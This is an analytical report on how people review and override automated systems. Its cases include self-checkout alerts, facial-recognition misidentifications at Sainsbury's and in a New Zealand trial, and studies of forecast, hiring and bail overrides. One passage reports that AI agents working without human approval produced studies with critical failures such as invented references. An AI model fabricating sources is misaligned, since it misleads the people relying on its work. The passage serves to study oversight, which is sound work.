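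Agreeing with the AI more often is good if the AI is right. A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons made the decisions no better. In the newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators who saw reasons wrongly rejected more entries. A rejection counted as wrong if an expert panel would have let the entry through, and panels can also misjudge unusual ideas.

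In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether somebody had a high income or a student had passed a course, which the researchers already knew. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy.

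An average can hide this problem. In the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, the AI was right about ten of every 12 pictures. These are the changes in the public's accuracy, in percentage points:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Reasons look better on average because the AI was usually right. But the middle column matters more to an organization that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, and reasons did more damage there. The AI alone was right 83% of the time, while people with its help averaged 76%, so an organization that cared only about the average could have used the AI alone.

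The doctors in that study resisted wrong explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the prediction came with written reasons and by 25.8 points when it came alone. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that this difference was not statistically significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against it, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

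Explanations help people catch errors on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. Those who saw explanations also corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, while those who saw only answers corrected 27.5%.

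The likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to judge it, so a reader can follow the explanation and find the step that fails. But a layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't tell whether it is irregular enough to be a concern. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* makes the similar point that people engage with an explanation when that is easier than doing the task themselves.

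Explanations can also lead reviewers to look for the wrong fault. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI system guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than others.

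The most worrying result for a till comes from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), which found that people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more and made less use of what only they knew. Attendants are there because they can see things the till can't, so the screen should give them a fact to check, such as "450 grams more than expected", and leave out any theory about what the customer is trying to do.

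### How much effort approval takes

Some designers deliberately make quick approval harder with features called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people, who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. These features made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than explanations alone did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy hard thinking, so a shop can't assume that these features will help all its staff.

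More recent work has found a similar trade-off. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent reminder that the AI could be wrong helped people judge when to rely on it. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

A forced delay prevents one-second approvals, but a reviewer can wait it out without examining the case. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word and the answer buttons appeared only at the end. People who saw these explanations still followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw none. The experiment had no version without the wait, so it doesn't show the effect of the wait alone.

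Delays also lengthen the wait for everyone in a queue. In the earlier example, one attendant takes 60 calls an hour at 45 seconds each, and customers wait 135 seconds on average. Adding five seconds to every call raises the average wait to 250 seconds, while adding them to only one call in ten raises it to about 143. Designers should therefore reserve delays for the few cases where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

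Many systems ask reviewers to type or select a reason. This is meant to make them think and to leave a record, but reviewers soon settle on the easiest reason and repeat it. Doctors whose stated reason is that they will monitor the patient often don't, and doctors in Alabama admitted picking a meaningless reason to get past an allergy alert. Asking for a reason only when a reviewer refuses is worse, because it makes approving easier than refusing. People in the label-checking experiment corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took more work than approving.

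It is better to ask reviewers what they found and have the system act on the answer. When an attendant selects "unscanned item", for example, the system should open the scanner, which the attendant needs anyway. Attendants then record what they found as part of doing the job, and a false answer is at least slightly inconvenient for them.

Offering money may not help much either. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus for questioning the model well, and it had no significant effect on their accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether the same model later answered similar questions better by imitating their questioning. A bonus for each error caught would be more direct and might work better, though it might also encourage reviewers to find errors that aren't there.

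### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a shop has two supervisors review every large refund, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of the fraudulent refunds get past both. But if the second supervisor catches only half of what the first missed, 5% get through.

Both supervisors can be careful and still miss the same cases. Suppose that out of 100 fraudulent refunds, five have paperwork that would fool anybody, and each supervisor misses another five by chance. Both will miss those first five and, on average, about a quarter of a case among the other 95, so just over 5% get through.

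People may also work less hard when they know somebody else is checking. If the first supervisor relaxes and misses 20%, and the second catches half of those, 10% get through. The shop then pays two people for the protection one careful supervisor would provide.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. A second nurse nearly always did, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Errors were no less common after these checks than after a single nurse's check, but the comparison is weak because so few of the doses that required a double check went without a full one.

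A laboratory study found that second checkers can become less careful without appearing to. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for faults. Half received pictures on which a robot had already marked the faults it found. Late in the task, the robot missed five faults. The people working with it found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, even though both groups spent about the same time looking.

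A shop can make a second check more independent by hiding the first supervisor's answer and giving the second supervisor different evidence. If one checks the receipt and the other watches the video of the sale, a forged receipt that fools the first may not fool the second. The shop also has to decide what happens when they disagree. If either can block a refund, and each independently makes the mistake of refusing 5% of honest customers, nearly 10% of honest customers get no refund. Paying for a second person makes no sense for most cases at a till.

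### More than yes or no

An attendant who finds a handbag on the self-checkout scale needs to ask the customer to lift it off, and neither "approve" nor "refuse" covers that. In other cases, the attendant needs to correct an item, pass a dispute to a supervisor or report that the till has the wrong weight on file. If the screen offers only a button to clear the alert, the shop records the same response for all of these.

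Reporting a faulty rule is probably the most neglected of these options. For *Self-Checkout Loss* (2020), a University of the Arts London study, Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues shadowed and interviewed attendants at four retailers. The systems for reporting problems to management were slow and awkward, and attendants had become apathetic about using them. Staff devised their own fixes, such as putting an object on top of a broken till, but these never spread beyond their store. Attendants can lose interest in a report button too if nobody reads the reports, so they should hear what happened to theirs.

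If attendants can pass a case up whenever they are unsure, the supervisor gets a queue of cases with no more evidence than the attendants had. Passing a case up works best when the supervisor has some extra power or information, such as access to the video.

People who supervise AI agents have similar options. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand by setting its task, limits and permissions. For example, a developer who blocks an agent from deleting files doesn't have to watch for delete commands.

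Reviewers may also do more good with a few early decisions than with many small approvals. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from research question to finished paper. When the agents worked without human approval, 72 of 100 studies had a critical failure, such as invented references or a question that the data couldn't answer. When a person had to approve the research question and method before any results were visible, and later the decision to publish, 16 of another 100 studies had a critical failure.

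The approvals don't account for all of the improvement, because the second set-up also used fixed code for the data and statistics, while in the first the AI wrote that code itself. A follow-up with 80 more runs suggested that the approvals and the fixed code each helped. Even with both, 35% of the studies lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. Still, the result fits what Anthropic saw among its own users, who rejected an agent's plans far more often than its individual requests.

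### A redesigned weight-alert screen

Gamman and colleagues found several reasons why attendants struggle with existing tills. Attendants couldn't read the screens from a distance, so they had to walk over and read the customer's list to confirm that an avocado had been entered as an avocado. Customers thought a red light meant the till was closed. Some attendants ignored the lights and watched the shoppers instead, and one said that tablets or extra screens would get little use because there was already too much to look at.

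The researchers proposed 20 changes but didn't have the funding to build prototypes or test them. A weight-alert screen could combine some of their ideas with the experimental results.

A well-designed review step would start by preventing some alerts. Customers often put their basket on the self-checkout scale before they scan anything, so Gamman and colleagues suggest a slot beside the till that is obviously shaped for a basket. When the scale finds a mismatch, the till would first prompt the customer to check the last item, and call the attendant only if that doesn't resolve the mismatch.

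The customer's own screen would then show large pictures of the last few items scanned. An attendant across the shop could compare the pictures with what is in the customer's hands, without carrying another device. A scale symbol would distinguish the call from an age check. The attendant would see no suspicion score and no guess about the cause, only the pictures and, close up, a line such as "Scale reads 450 g more than expected". They would look in the bag and then choose one of five buttons of equal size:

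| What the attendant finds | Button | What the till does |
|---|---|---|
| An item that the customer hasn't scanned | Add item | Opens the scanner |
| A different product from the one on the bill | Change item | Removes the wrong entry and opens the product menu |
| A handbag or basket on the scale | Lift off and reweigh | Continues if the weight now matches |
| Only goods that the customer has scanned | Wrong weight on file | Lets the sale continue and reports the product |
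| A dispute, or something the attendant can't resolve | Call supervisor | Holds the sale and sends the supervisor the details |

The buttons require no typing, and the check involves no forced delay or second reviewer, because a €2.50 item doesn't justify either. The new screen should take about as long to use as the old one, since the attendant has to move the bag or scan the item anyway. But if choosing among five buttons adds even five seconds, the queue grows as it would with a forced delay, so a shop should time the new screen at a few tills before installing it everywhere.

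A tired attendant will soon learn that "Wrong weight on file" is the quickest way to clear an alert. The till can partly check that answer. If the same type of loaf has matched its recorded weight 200 times that day, the file is probably right, and the till can prompt the attendant to rescan the last few items before it releases the sale. "Lift off and reweigh" is harder to check. If a jar is hidden in a handbag, lifting the bag off the scale removes the jar too, so the weight matches and the attendant will find the jar only by looking inside the bag.

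## Checking a face match before acting on it

A weight alert identifies the till the attendant needs to go to, but by the time a manager reads a face match from a camera, the person has walked in among the other shoppers. The manager has to judge whether the software matched the right face and then find that person. In 2026, staff at two Sainsbury's supermarkets in London made innocent customers leave, apparently because they mistook them for the people the software had matched.

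### From the watchlist to the shop floor

Sainsbury's uses a system from Facewatch, a British company that supplies more than 125 retailers. The system relies on a watchlist of people those retailers have reported. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy campaign group, objects that a shop can put someone on the watchlist without an investigation or conviction.

Software compares every visitor's face with the list. According to Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, a second algorithm then checks each possible match, and the company sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts considers it a match. The alert arrives within four seconds, down from an average of nine in January, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. At an ordinary walking pace, a shopper gets about five metres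 into the shop in that time. But an unanswered alert can stay on the device for up to an hour, and the person may have left by then.

Shop staff must then verify the match, find the person and approach them. A mistake can enter at any step:

| Step | Possible mistake | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff put somebody on the watchlist | The person did nothing wrong, or the picture is poor | A colleague who watches the video first |
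| Software finds a match | The visitor only resembles the listed person | The second algorithm or an analyst |
| Facewatch checks the match | A lookalike gets through | A manager who compares the two pictures |
| The alert reaches a device | Staff read it long after the person came in | A clear time stamp and a short expiry |
| Staff look for the person | They pick another shopper | A full-length picture from today |
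| Staff approach | They ignore signs of a mistake | A rule to stop and check again |

Comparing faces cannot correct an unjust watchlist entry. In April 2025, staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. The shop's video confirmed that he had bought one packet of cat treats on that visit, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). A manager who compared Long's face with the watchlist picture would have correctly found a match. Only someone who checked the video of the supposed theft could have found the mistake.

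### Right alert, wrong shopper

Warren Rajah, 42, was shopping at Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle on 27 January 2026 when staff took his shopping and told him to leave, according to Newswav's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a criminal after facial recognition error*. The shop was one of six in London that had recently received the facial recognition system, as Pavlyuk reported in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*. Some later reports date the incident to February or to the previous September, but September is too early because Sainsbury's was then testing the system only in Sydenham and Bath.

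The person on the watchlist was in the shop at the same time. One member of staff looked back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face before nodding to her colleagues, so somebody did check the match and still got it wrong. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to prove he wasn't on the list. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

On 6 August, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was at the East Dulwich branch buying drinks for a show. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card at a self-checkout and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers came instead and refused to serve him because of an incident earlier that week. On his way out, he saw his own face on an overhead screen with a red ring round it.

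Facewatch said that its system had correctly identified somebody else and that staff had approached Arnold by mistake. Neither company explained the ring in its statement. If the ring marked a match, the software had picked out Arnold after all, but some shop screens outline every face they detect.

The full trolley and loyalty card were a good reason to look at the picture again, though they didn't prove innocence, since someone who has stolen before may pay on a later visit. Arnold's friend went in about five minutes later and paid for the same shopping. Sainsbury's apologised, gave Arnold £150 in vouchers and paused the system at that branch while it retrained staff. It has since switched the system back on, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury's facial recognition returns to store that wrongly ejected innocent shopper*.

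Both companies blamed human error in each case. If they are right, the software worked correctly, but nobody would have approached either man without an alert. Unless Sainsbury's gave staff a workable way to find the right person, blaming them also makes them a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who are blamed for a system's failure when they had little control over it.

A better screen would help, because staff have two comparisons to make. Matching today's camera picture with an old watchlist picture is hard, since people change their hair and the old picture may be blurred. Matching a shopper with today's picture is much easier, because they are still wearing the same coat. Staff who hold the watchlist picture up against a shopper skip the easy comparison. (It isn't clear which picture staff used in Rajah's case.)

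### What 99.98% accuracy leaves out

After Arnold's complaint, Sainsbury's said that customers could be reassured by Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy rate and by a trained manager's review of every match. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* reported that the rate covers the two algorithms and Facewatch's own human check, but nothing after the alert reaches the shop's device. It therefore excludes mistakes by shop staff, however often they eject an innocent person. On the companies' account, Rajah's and Arnold's cases don't lower the rate. Long's doesn't either, because the software would have matched Long's face correctly.

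The number of wrong alerts also depends on what the remaining 0.02% is a share of. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts from January to June 2026, or about 1,643 a day. If 0.02% of those alerts were wrong, there were about 60 wrong alerts. If the software wrongly flagged 0.02% of all visitors, there were far more. According to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*, Facewatch has also described the 0.02% as a tolerance band that further checks remove before alerts reach staff. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the 99.98% already includes human review.

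A Facewatch alert means only that somebody may be on the list, but the company presents all 297,433 alerts as visits by known repeat offenders (Mitchell, 2026, *UK retailers get 297,433 alerts on repeat offenders*). Shops can mark an alert as "no match", so Facewatch presumably knows what share of alerts they mark this way. That share would be more useful to a retailer than the accuracy rate.

Responding to earlier complaints, Facewatch said that three errors were extremely rare compared with the more than 500,000 alerts it sends each year, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers' AI facial recognition technology 'falsely accusing' shoppers of theft*. That count includes only the cases that came to light, and leaves out shoppers who were too embarrassed to complain.

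### When few visitors are on the list

Arnold argued that even a small error rate affects many people when a chain has millions of customers a week. Take a store with 20,000 visits a week, and assume that the system recognises 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.02% of everybody else:

| Visits by listed people | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
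| 100 | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 31% |

The number of wrong alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all visitors are innocent in every row. In the store with ten visits by listed people, a manager would have to reject almost one match in three, even though the software raises no alert for 99.98% of innocent visitors.

This probably overstates Facewatch's error rate. If 2,000 of the thousands of shops that use its system were as busy as this store, they would receive about 208,000 wrong alerts in six months, or 70% of all the alerts the company sent, and staff would surely have noticed. Still, a high accuracy rate is as weak as evidence here as it was for the bagging scale. *Facial recognition* (2026) estimates that software that labelled every visitor innocent would be 99.99% accurate.

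A long watchlist makes false matches more likely. Suppose the chance of confusing a visitor with any one listed person is one in 50 million. With 10,000 people on the list, 0.02% of innocent visitors trigger a false alert, compared with 0.0002% for a list of 100. A shop that shares its list with others will catch more offenders, but each name it adds also raises the chance of accusing an innocent visitor.

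A retailer comparing suppliers could use the British police's definitions. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the cameras, and its measure of "application accuracy" includes the decisions of the people who act on alerts.

### Less theft, and bans without a hearing

Shops have good reasons to want such a system. The British Retail Consortium counts about 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse against shop staff a day, up from 455 in 2019–20. Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% at its first two trial stores, and that 92% of the offenders the system identified did not return (IBTimes UK, *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion*). By July 2026, Sainsbury's had the system in 55 stores and planned to add it to as many as 150 more before Christmas (Retail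 Gazette, *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*, 2026).

Two stores are a small sample. If Sainsbury's chose them because crime there was unusually high, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Police-recorded shoplifting in England and Wales fell by 4% in the year to March 2026, much too little to explain a drop of 46%. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because a thief who comes back with a covered face looks the same in the data as one who stays away. Some thieves may steal from a different shop instead.

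Big Brother Watch wants Sainsbury's to abandon the technology. It argues that mistakes are inevitable when a chain scans so many people, and that shoppers can be barred from several shops without a hearing or even a warning. A fall in theft doesn't resolve the complaint about hearings, since a watchlist can reduce theft and still include someone like Long. Shops have always banned people on their own judgement, but a ban that depends on a guard's memory is seldom enforced in another town.

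A wrong match may soon have more serious consequences. Facewatch plans to alert the police automatically when the system matches the most serious offenders, so a manager's mistake could then lead to a confrontation with police.

### Two people who must agree

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested a stricter procedure in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each store kept its own watchlist, and staff could add people only for seriously harmful behaviour. They could not add anyone who was under 18 or who they thought was vulnerable. When the system raised an alert, two trained staff members had to verify the match before anyone acted on it.

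The country's Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial, and the analytics firm Scarlatti evaluated it. The first three figures below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The others come from Scarlatti's evaluation, as reported in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

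| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of one person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts that led staff to approach somebody | About 870 |
| Wrong people approached | 9 |
| Wrong people asked to leave | 2 |

Staff did not confirm 534 alerts, or 31%. Some of those may have been correct alerts for people who left before anyone could check. Even if all 534 were false matches, the software raised a false alert only once in about 420,000 scans, which means false alerts can be rare per scan and still make up a large share of all alerts. The system required a similarity score of at least 90% at first and 92.5% later, but staff confirmed only 69% of alerts, so the score evidently isn't the probability that a match is right.

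The high refusal rate also suggests that the reviewers weren't rubber-stamping alerts. They had time to look at each one, because each store received about 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days. If two people had each spent two minutes on every alert, the check would have taken less than five hours per store over the trial.

By Scarlatti's count, about 1% of the approaches were to the wrong person, but the true share may be higher because stores kept poor records. According to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, the Commissioner estimated in the full report that verification failed in up to 13 cases, and found another 104 with unclear or incomplete notes. Sagen, a critic of the trial, counts all 117 as potential failures, but in 73 of them the notes don't establish that staff approached anybody. Even if staff approached the wrong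 person in all of the other 44, those cases would be about 5% of all approaches.

The count of mistakes rose as outsiders looked more closely. Foodstuffs first reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* pointed out that all five were misidentifications, and Scarlatti then found nine. This increase is a reason to be wary of Facewatch's count of three.

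One of the wrongly accused shoppers was Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman whom staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook for a banned thief. The shop called the mistake "a genuine case of human error" (Conchie, 2024, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*). The Rotorua Daily Post reported that Solomon had offered staff three forms of photo identification. Identification can clear a shopper only if the shop knows the name of the person it banned, but staff who see three documents should at least stop and check.

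Scarlatti attributed all nine wrong approaches to failures in the human process, but the remedy differs from the one for the Sainsbury's cases. Consumer NZ described the first five as false matches by the software, which staff should have caught by comparing the pictures. At Sainsbury's, staff reportedly had a correct match but chose the wrong shopper. A second person at a screen can catch a false match but can't prevent a colleague from approaching the wrong shopper. To prevent that, both employees also have to look at the shopper, or follow the person on video from the door.

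Foodstuffs has since tightened its rules. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets the score at 93% and requires two people to approve each watchlist entry as well as each match. Staff are trained to verify a person's identity from video. Stores review their lists every three months for poor pictures and entries that cause too many false alerts. They remove offenders after two years at most. The rules don't require the two reviewers to answer separately. A store could have each reviewer answer on their own device before the system marks a match as confirmed, which would also stop staff from skipping the check.

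Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harm, such as assaults and abuse, by 16% during the trial, or roughly 100 incidents. About half of the reduction came from staff approaching offenders and the rest from offenders staying away. A later estimate, covering the period up to July 2026, was a reduction of 13% in serious harm and 23% in shoplifting. These estimates cover many more stores than Sainsbury's 46% figure, but Foodstuffs paid for the evaluation. The comparison stores also stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators relied more on changes over time.

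If the figures are right, the trial prevented about 11 serious incidents for each person approached by mistake. Many people would accept that, though the people wrongly approached may not be the ones who benefit. The Commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law, but he could not be confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. He therefore insisted on human checks, but these may not remove the bias, because people also find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups they see less often.

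### Rite Aid and the regulators

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face matching in hundreds of stores from at least October 2012 to July 2020 with few of these safeguards. The system sent match alerts to employees by email or phone, and the company told them to act on these alerts, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of failing to prevent harm to customers.

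The FTC's complaint said Rite Aid used low-quality pictures, didn't monitor how often matches were false, and didn't train employees properly. The company later required employees to report bad matches but did nothing to make sure they did. Fox Business reported in *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* that the system produced thousands of false matches. Some matched customers to people whom stores thousands of miles away had put on the list, and sometimes the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores. Those alerts were suspect before anyone compared faces, and lists limited to nearby stores would have prevented many of them.

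Rite Aid settled and agreed to stop using the technology for five years. If it resumes, it must first set up a monitoring programme.

Regulators elsewhere have since been more willing to allow face matching under conditions. Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled in November 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken privacy law by using face matching. Bunnings appealed, and a tribunal partly reversed the ruling in February 2026, as Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*. New Zealand now has a biometrics code that covers such systems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner warns in its *Rule 8 examples* that poor watchlist pictures may make a system too inaccurate to comply with the code.

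In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office closed an inspection of Facewatch in 2023 without demanding any action, satisfied that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose. Sainsbury's began its trial two years later, so the inspection can't have examined how Sainsbury's managers check a match or find the person it refers to.

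## Deciding how far staff may depart from the machine

Staff who doubt a face match can compare the two pictures again, but a store manager who doubts the ordering system's advice to buy 140 loaves for Saturday can't check it yet, because nobody knows how many customers will come. The manager may have heard about a street party, or may just feel that 140 looks low. A retailer that lets managers change orders gets some changes based on local knowledge and others based on a hunch.

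### Removing more error than you add

Departing from a recommendation helps only if the person knows something relevant that the model lacks, and if using that knowledge removes more error than the person adds. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied merchants who could change sales forecasts at a chain of spare-parts shops. Their web appendix gives the condition as a formula. Let ε be the error in the system's forecast and η the merchant's change. If the changes have no overall bias, what matters is the variance of the error, a measure of how widely it spreads:

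var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The last term is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The forecast improves only if that term is larger in magnitude than var(η), the extra spread that the merchant's changes add.

The condition is easier to use if we split the change in two. Suppose the merchant sees a part of the system's error, u, and removes it, but also makes an unrelated mistake, v. Then η = −u + v, and the condition becomes

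var(u) > var(v)

Suppose a store manager knows about local events that typically change Saturday's sales by 20 loaves, and typically misjudges their effect by 10. Adjusting the orders for these events removes a variance of 400 (20²) and adds 100 (10²), so the orders improve. A manager who knows the neighbourhood only vaguely might remove an error of 5 loaves and add one of 15, which removes a variance of 25 and adds 225. The shop would do better to ignore this manager's adjustments, even though the manager knows something the system doesn't.

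By this calculation, the merchants at the spare-parts chain removed about 2,065 in variance and added about 296, so their changes made the forecasts more accurate.

### Store orders and profit

Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied five stores of a supermarket chain whose managers could change automated orders. Across 19,417 combinations of product and store, managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They seem to have allowed for the cost of handling goods in the store and the sales that better-stocked shelves might bring, which the system did not include.

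Van Donselaar and colleagues then turned the managers' habits into a rule for correcting the automated orders. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The managers' knowledge was useful, but a computer could apply it more consistently once the company had identified it.

Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides more directly, in an experiment at a car-parts retailer. A data-driven tool picked out products that stores should stop selling, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage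 but lowered it for mature and declining ones. That fits the condition, since the tool has less sales history to use for newer products.

In the later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, by contrast, letting merchants change the forecast raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The merchants changed only an input, and the algorithm still worked out how much stock to hold. This may be a better way to use what people know, because merchants can supply facts the algorithm lacks without having to do the calculation themselves. But the two experiments also concerned different decisions, so comparing them doesn't prove this.

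The appendix shows that 97% of the gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. In three of the lower-earning tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet merchants changed about four-fifths of the forecasts for established products, whether those products earned a lot or a little. They could have skipped most of that work and made the chain slightly more money.

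FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes another study of a car-parts retailer, by Choi and colleagues, which covered one product category. Managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations. Overriding was probably a mistake in 38% of all cases, or about four overrides in five. In another 10% of cases, managers accepted a recommendation they could perhaps have improved. They did better with new products and those with volatile demand.

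### The size and direction of a change

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust a computer's prediction of demand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones.

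A working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives separate figures for a retailer, whose planners changed about one weekly forecast in ten:

| Planners' change | Average error before | Average error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| Downward | 41% | 29% | 21% |

The typical forecast that planners raised was about right before the change and 39% too high after it. Among increases below the median of 33%, only 36% were in the right direction, which is worse than chance. Large increases were in the right direction 61% of the time.

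The planners said they were aiming for accuracy, though a planner might raise forecasts on purpose because an empty shelf looks worse than a full stockroom. Padding a forecast makes orders cost more than they should, because ordering systems assume that the forecast is unbiased.

At the retailer, a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales was more accurate than both the computer's forecast and the planners' revised version. The planners may have been changing forecasts because they could see the system was poor. If so, a better system would have helped more than better planners.

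In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, and upward changes were again more harmful. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Statistically correcting for their usual bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company can still use its planners' knowledge while reducing the effect of their optimism.

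### Recruiters, judges and call workers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed substantially longer, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days.

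The researchers reasoned that if managers chose a yellow applicant over a green one only when they had learned something good about the yellow one, the managers who did this most should have hired the best workers. But across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Where the firms measured output per hour, these workers did not make up for leaving sooner by producing more.

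The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as one who ignored them. Managers weren't randomly given more or less freedom either. The researchers tried to allow for both problems, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment's. The study also compares managers' overall records, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent.

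Judges often set risk scores aside. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges in a large American city were right to do so. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than an equally skilled strict one, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, but courts assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from judges who released similar people.

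Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

It would have been hard to pick out those judges in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. But the sample had just 62 judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, so the best group contained only a few people.

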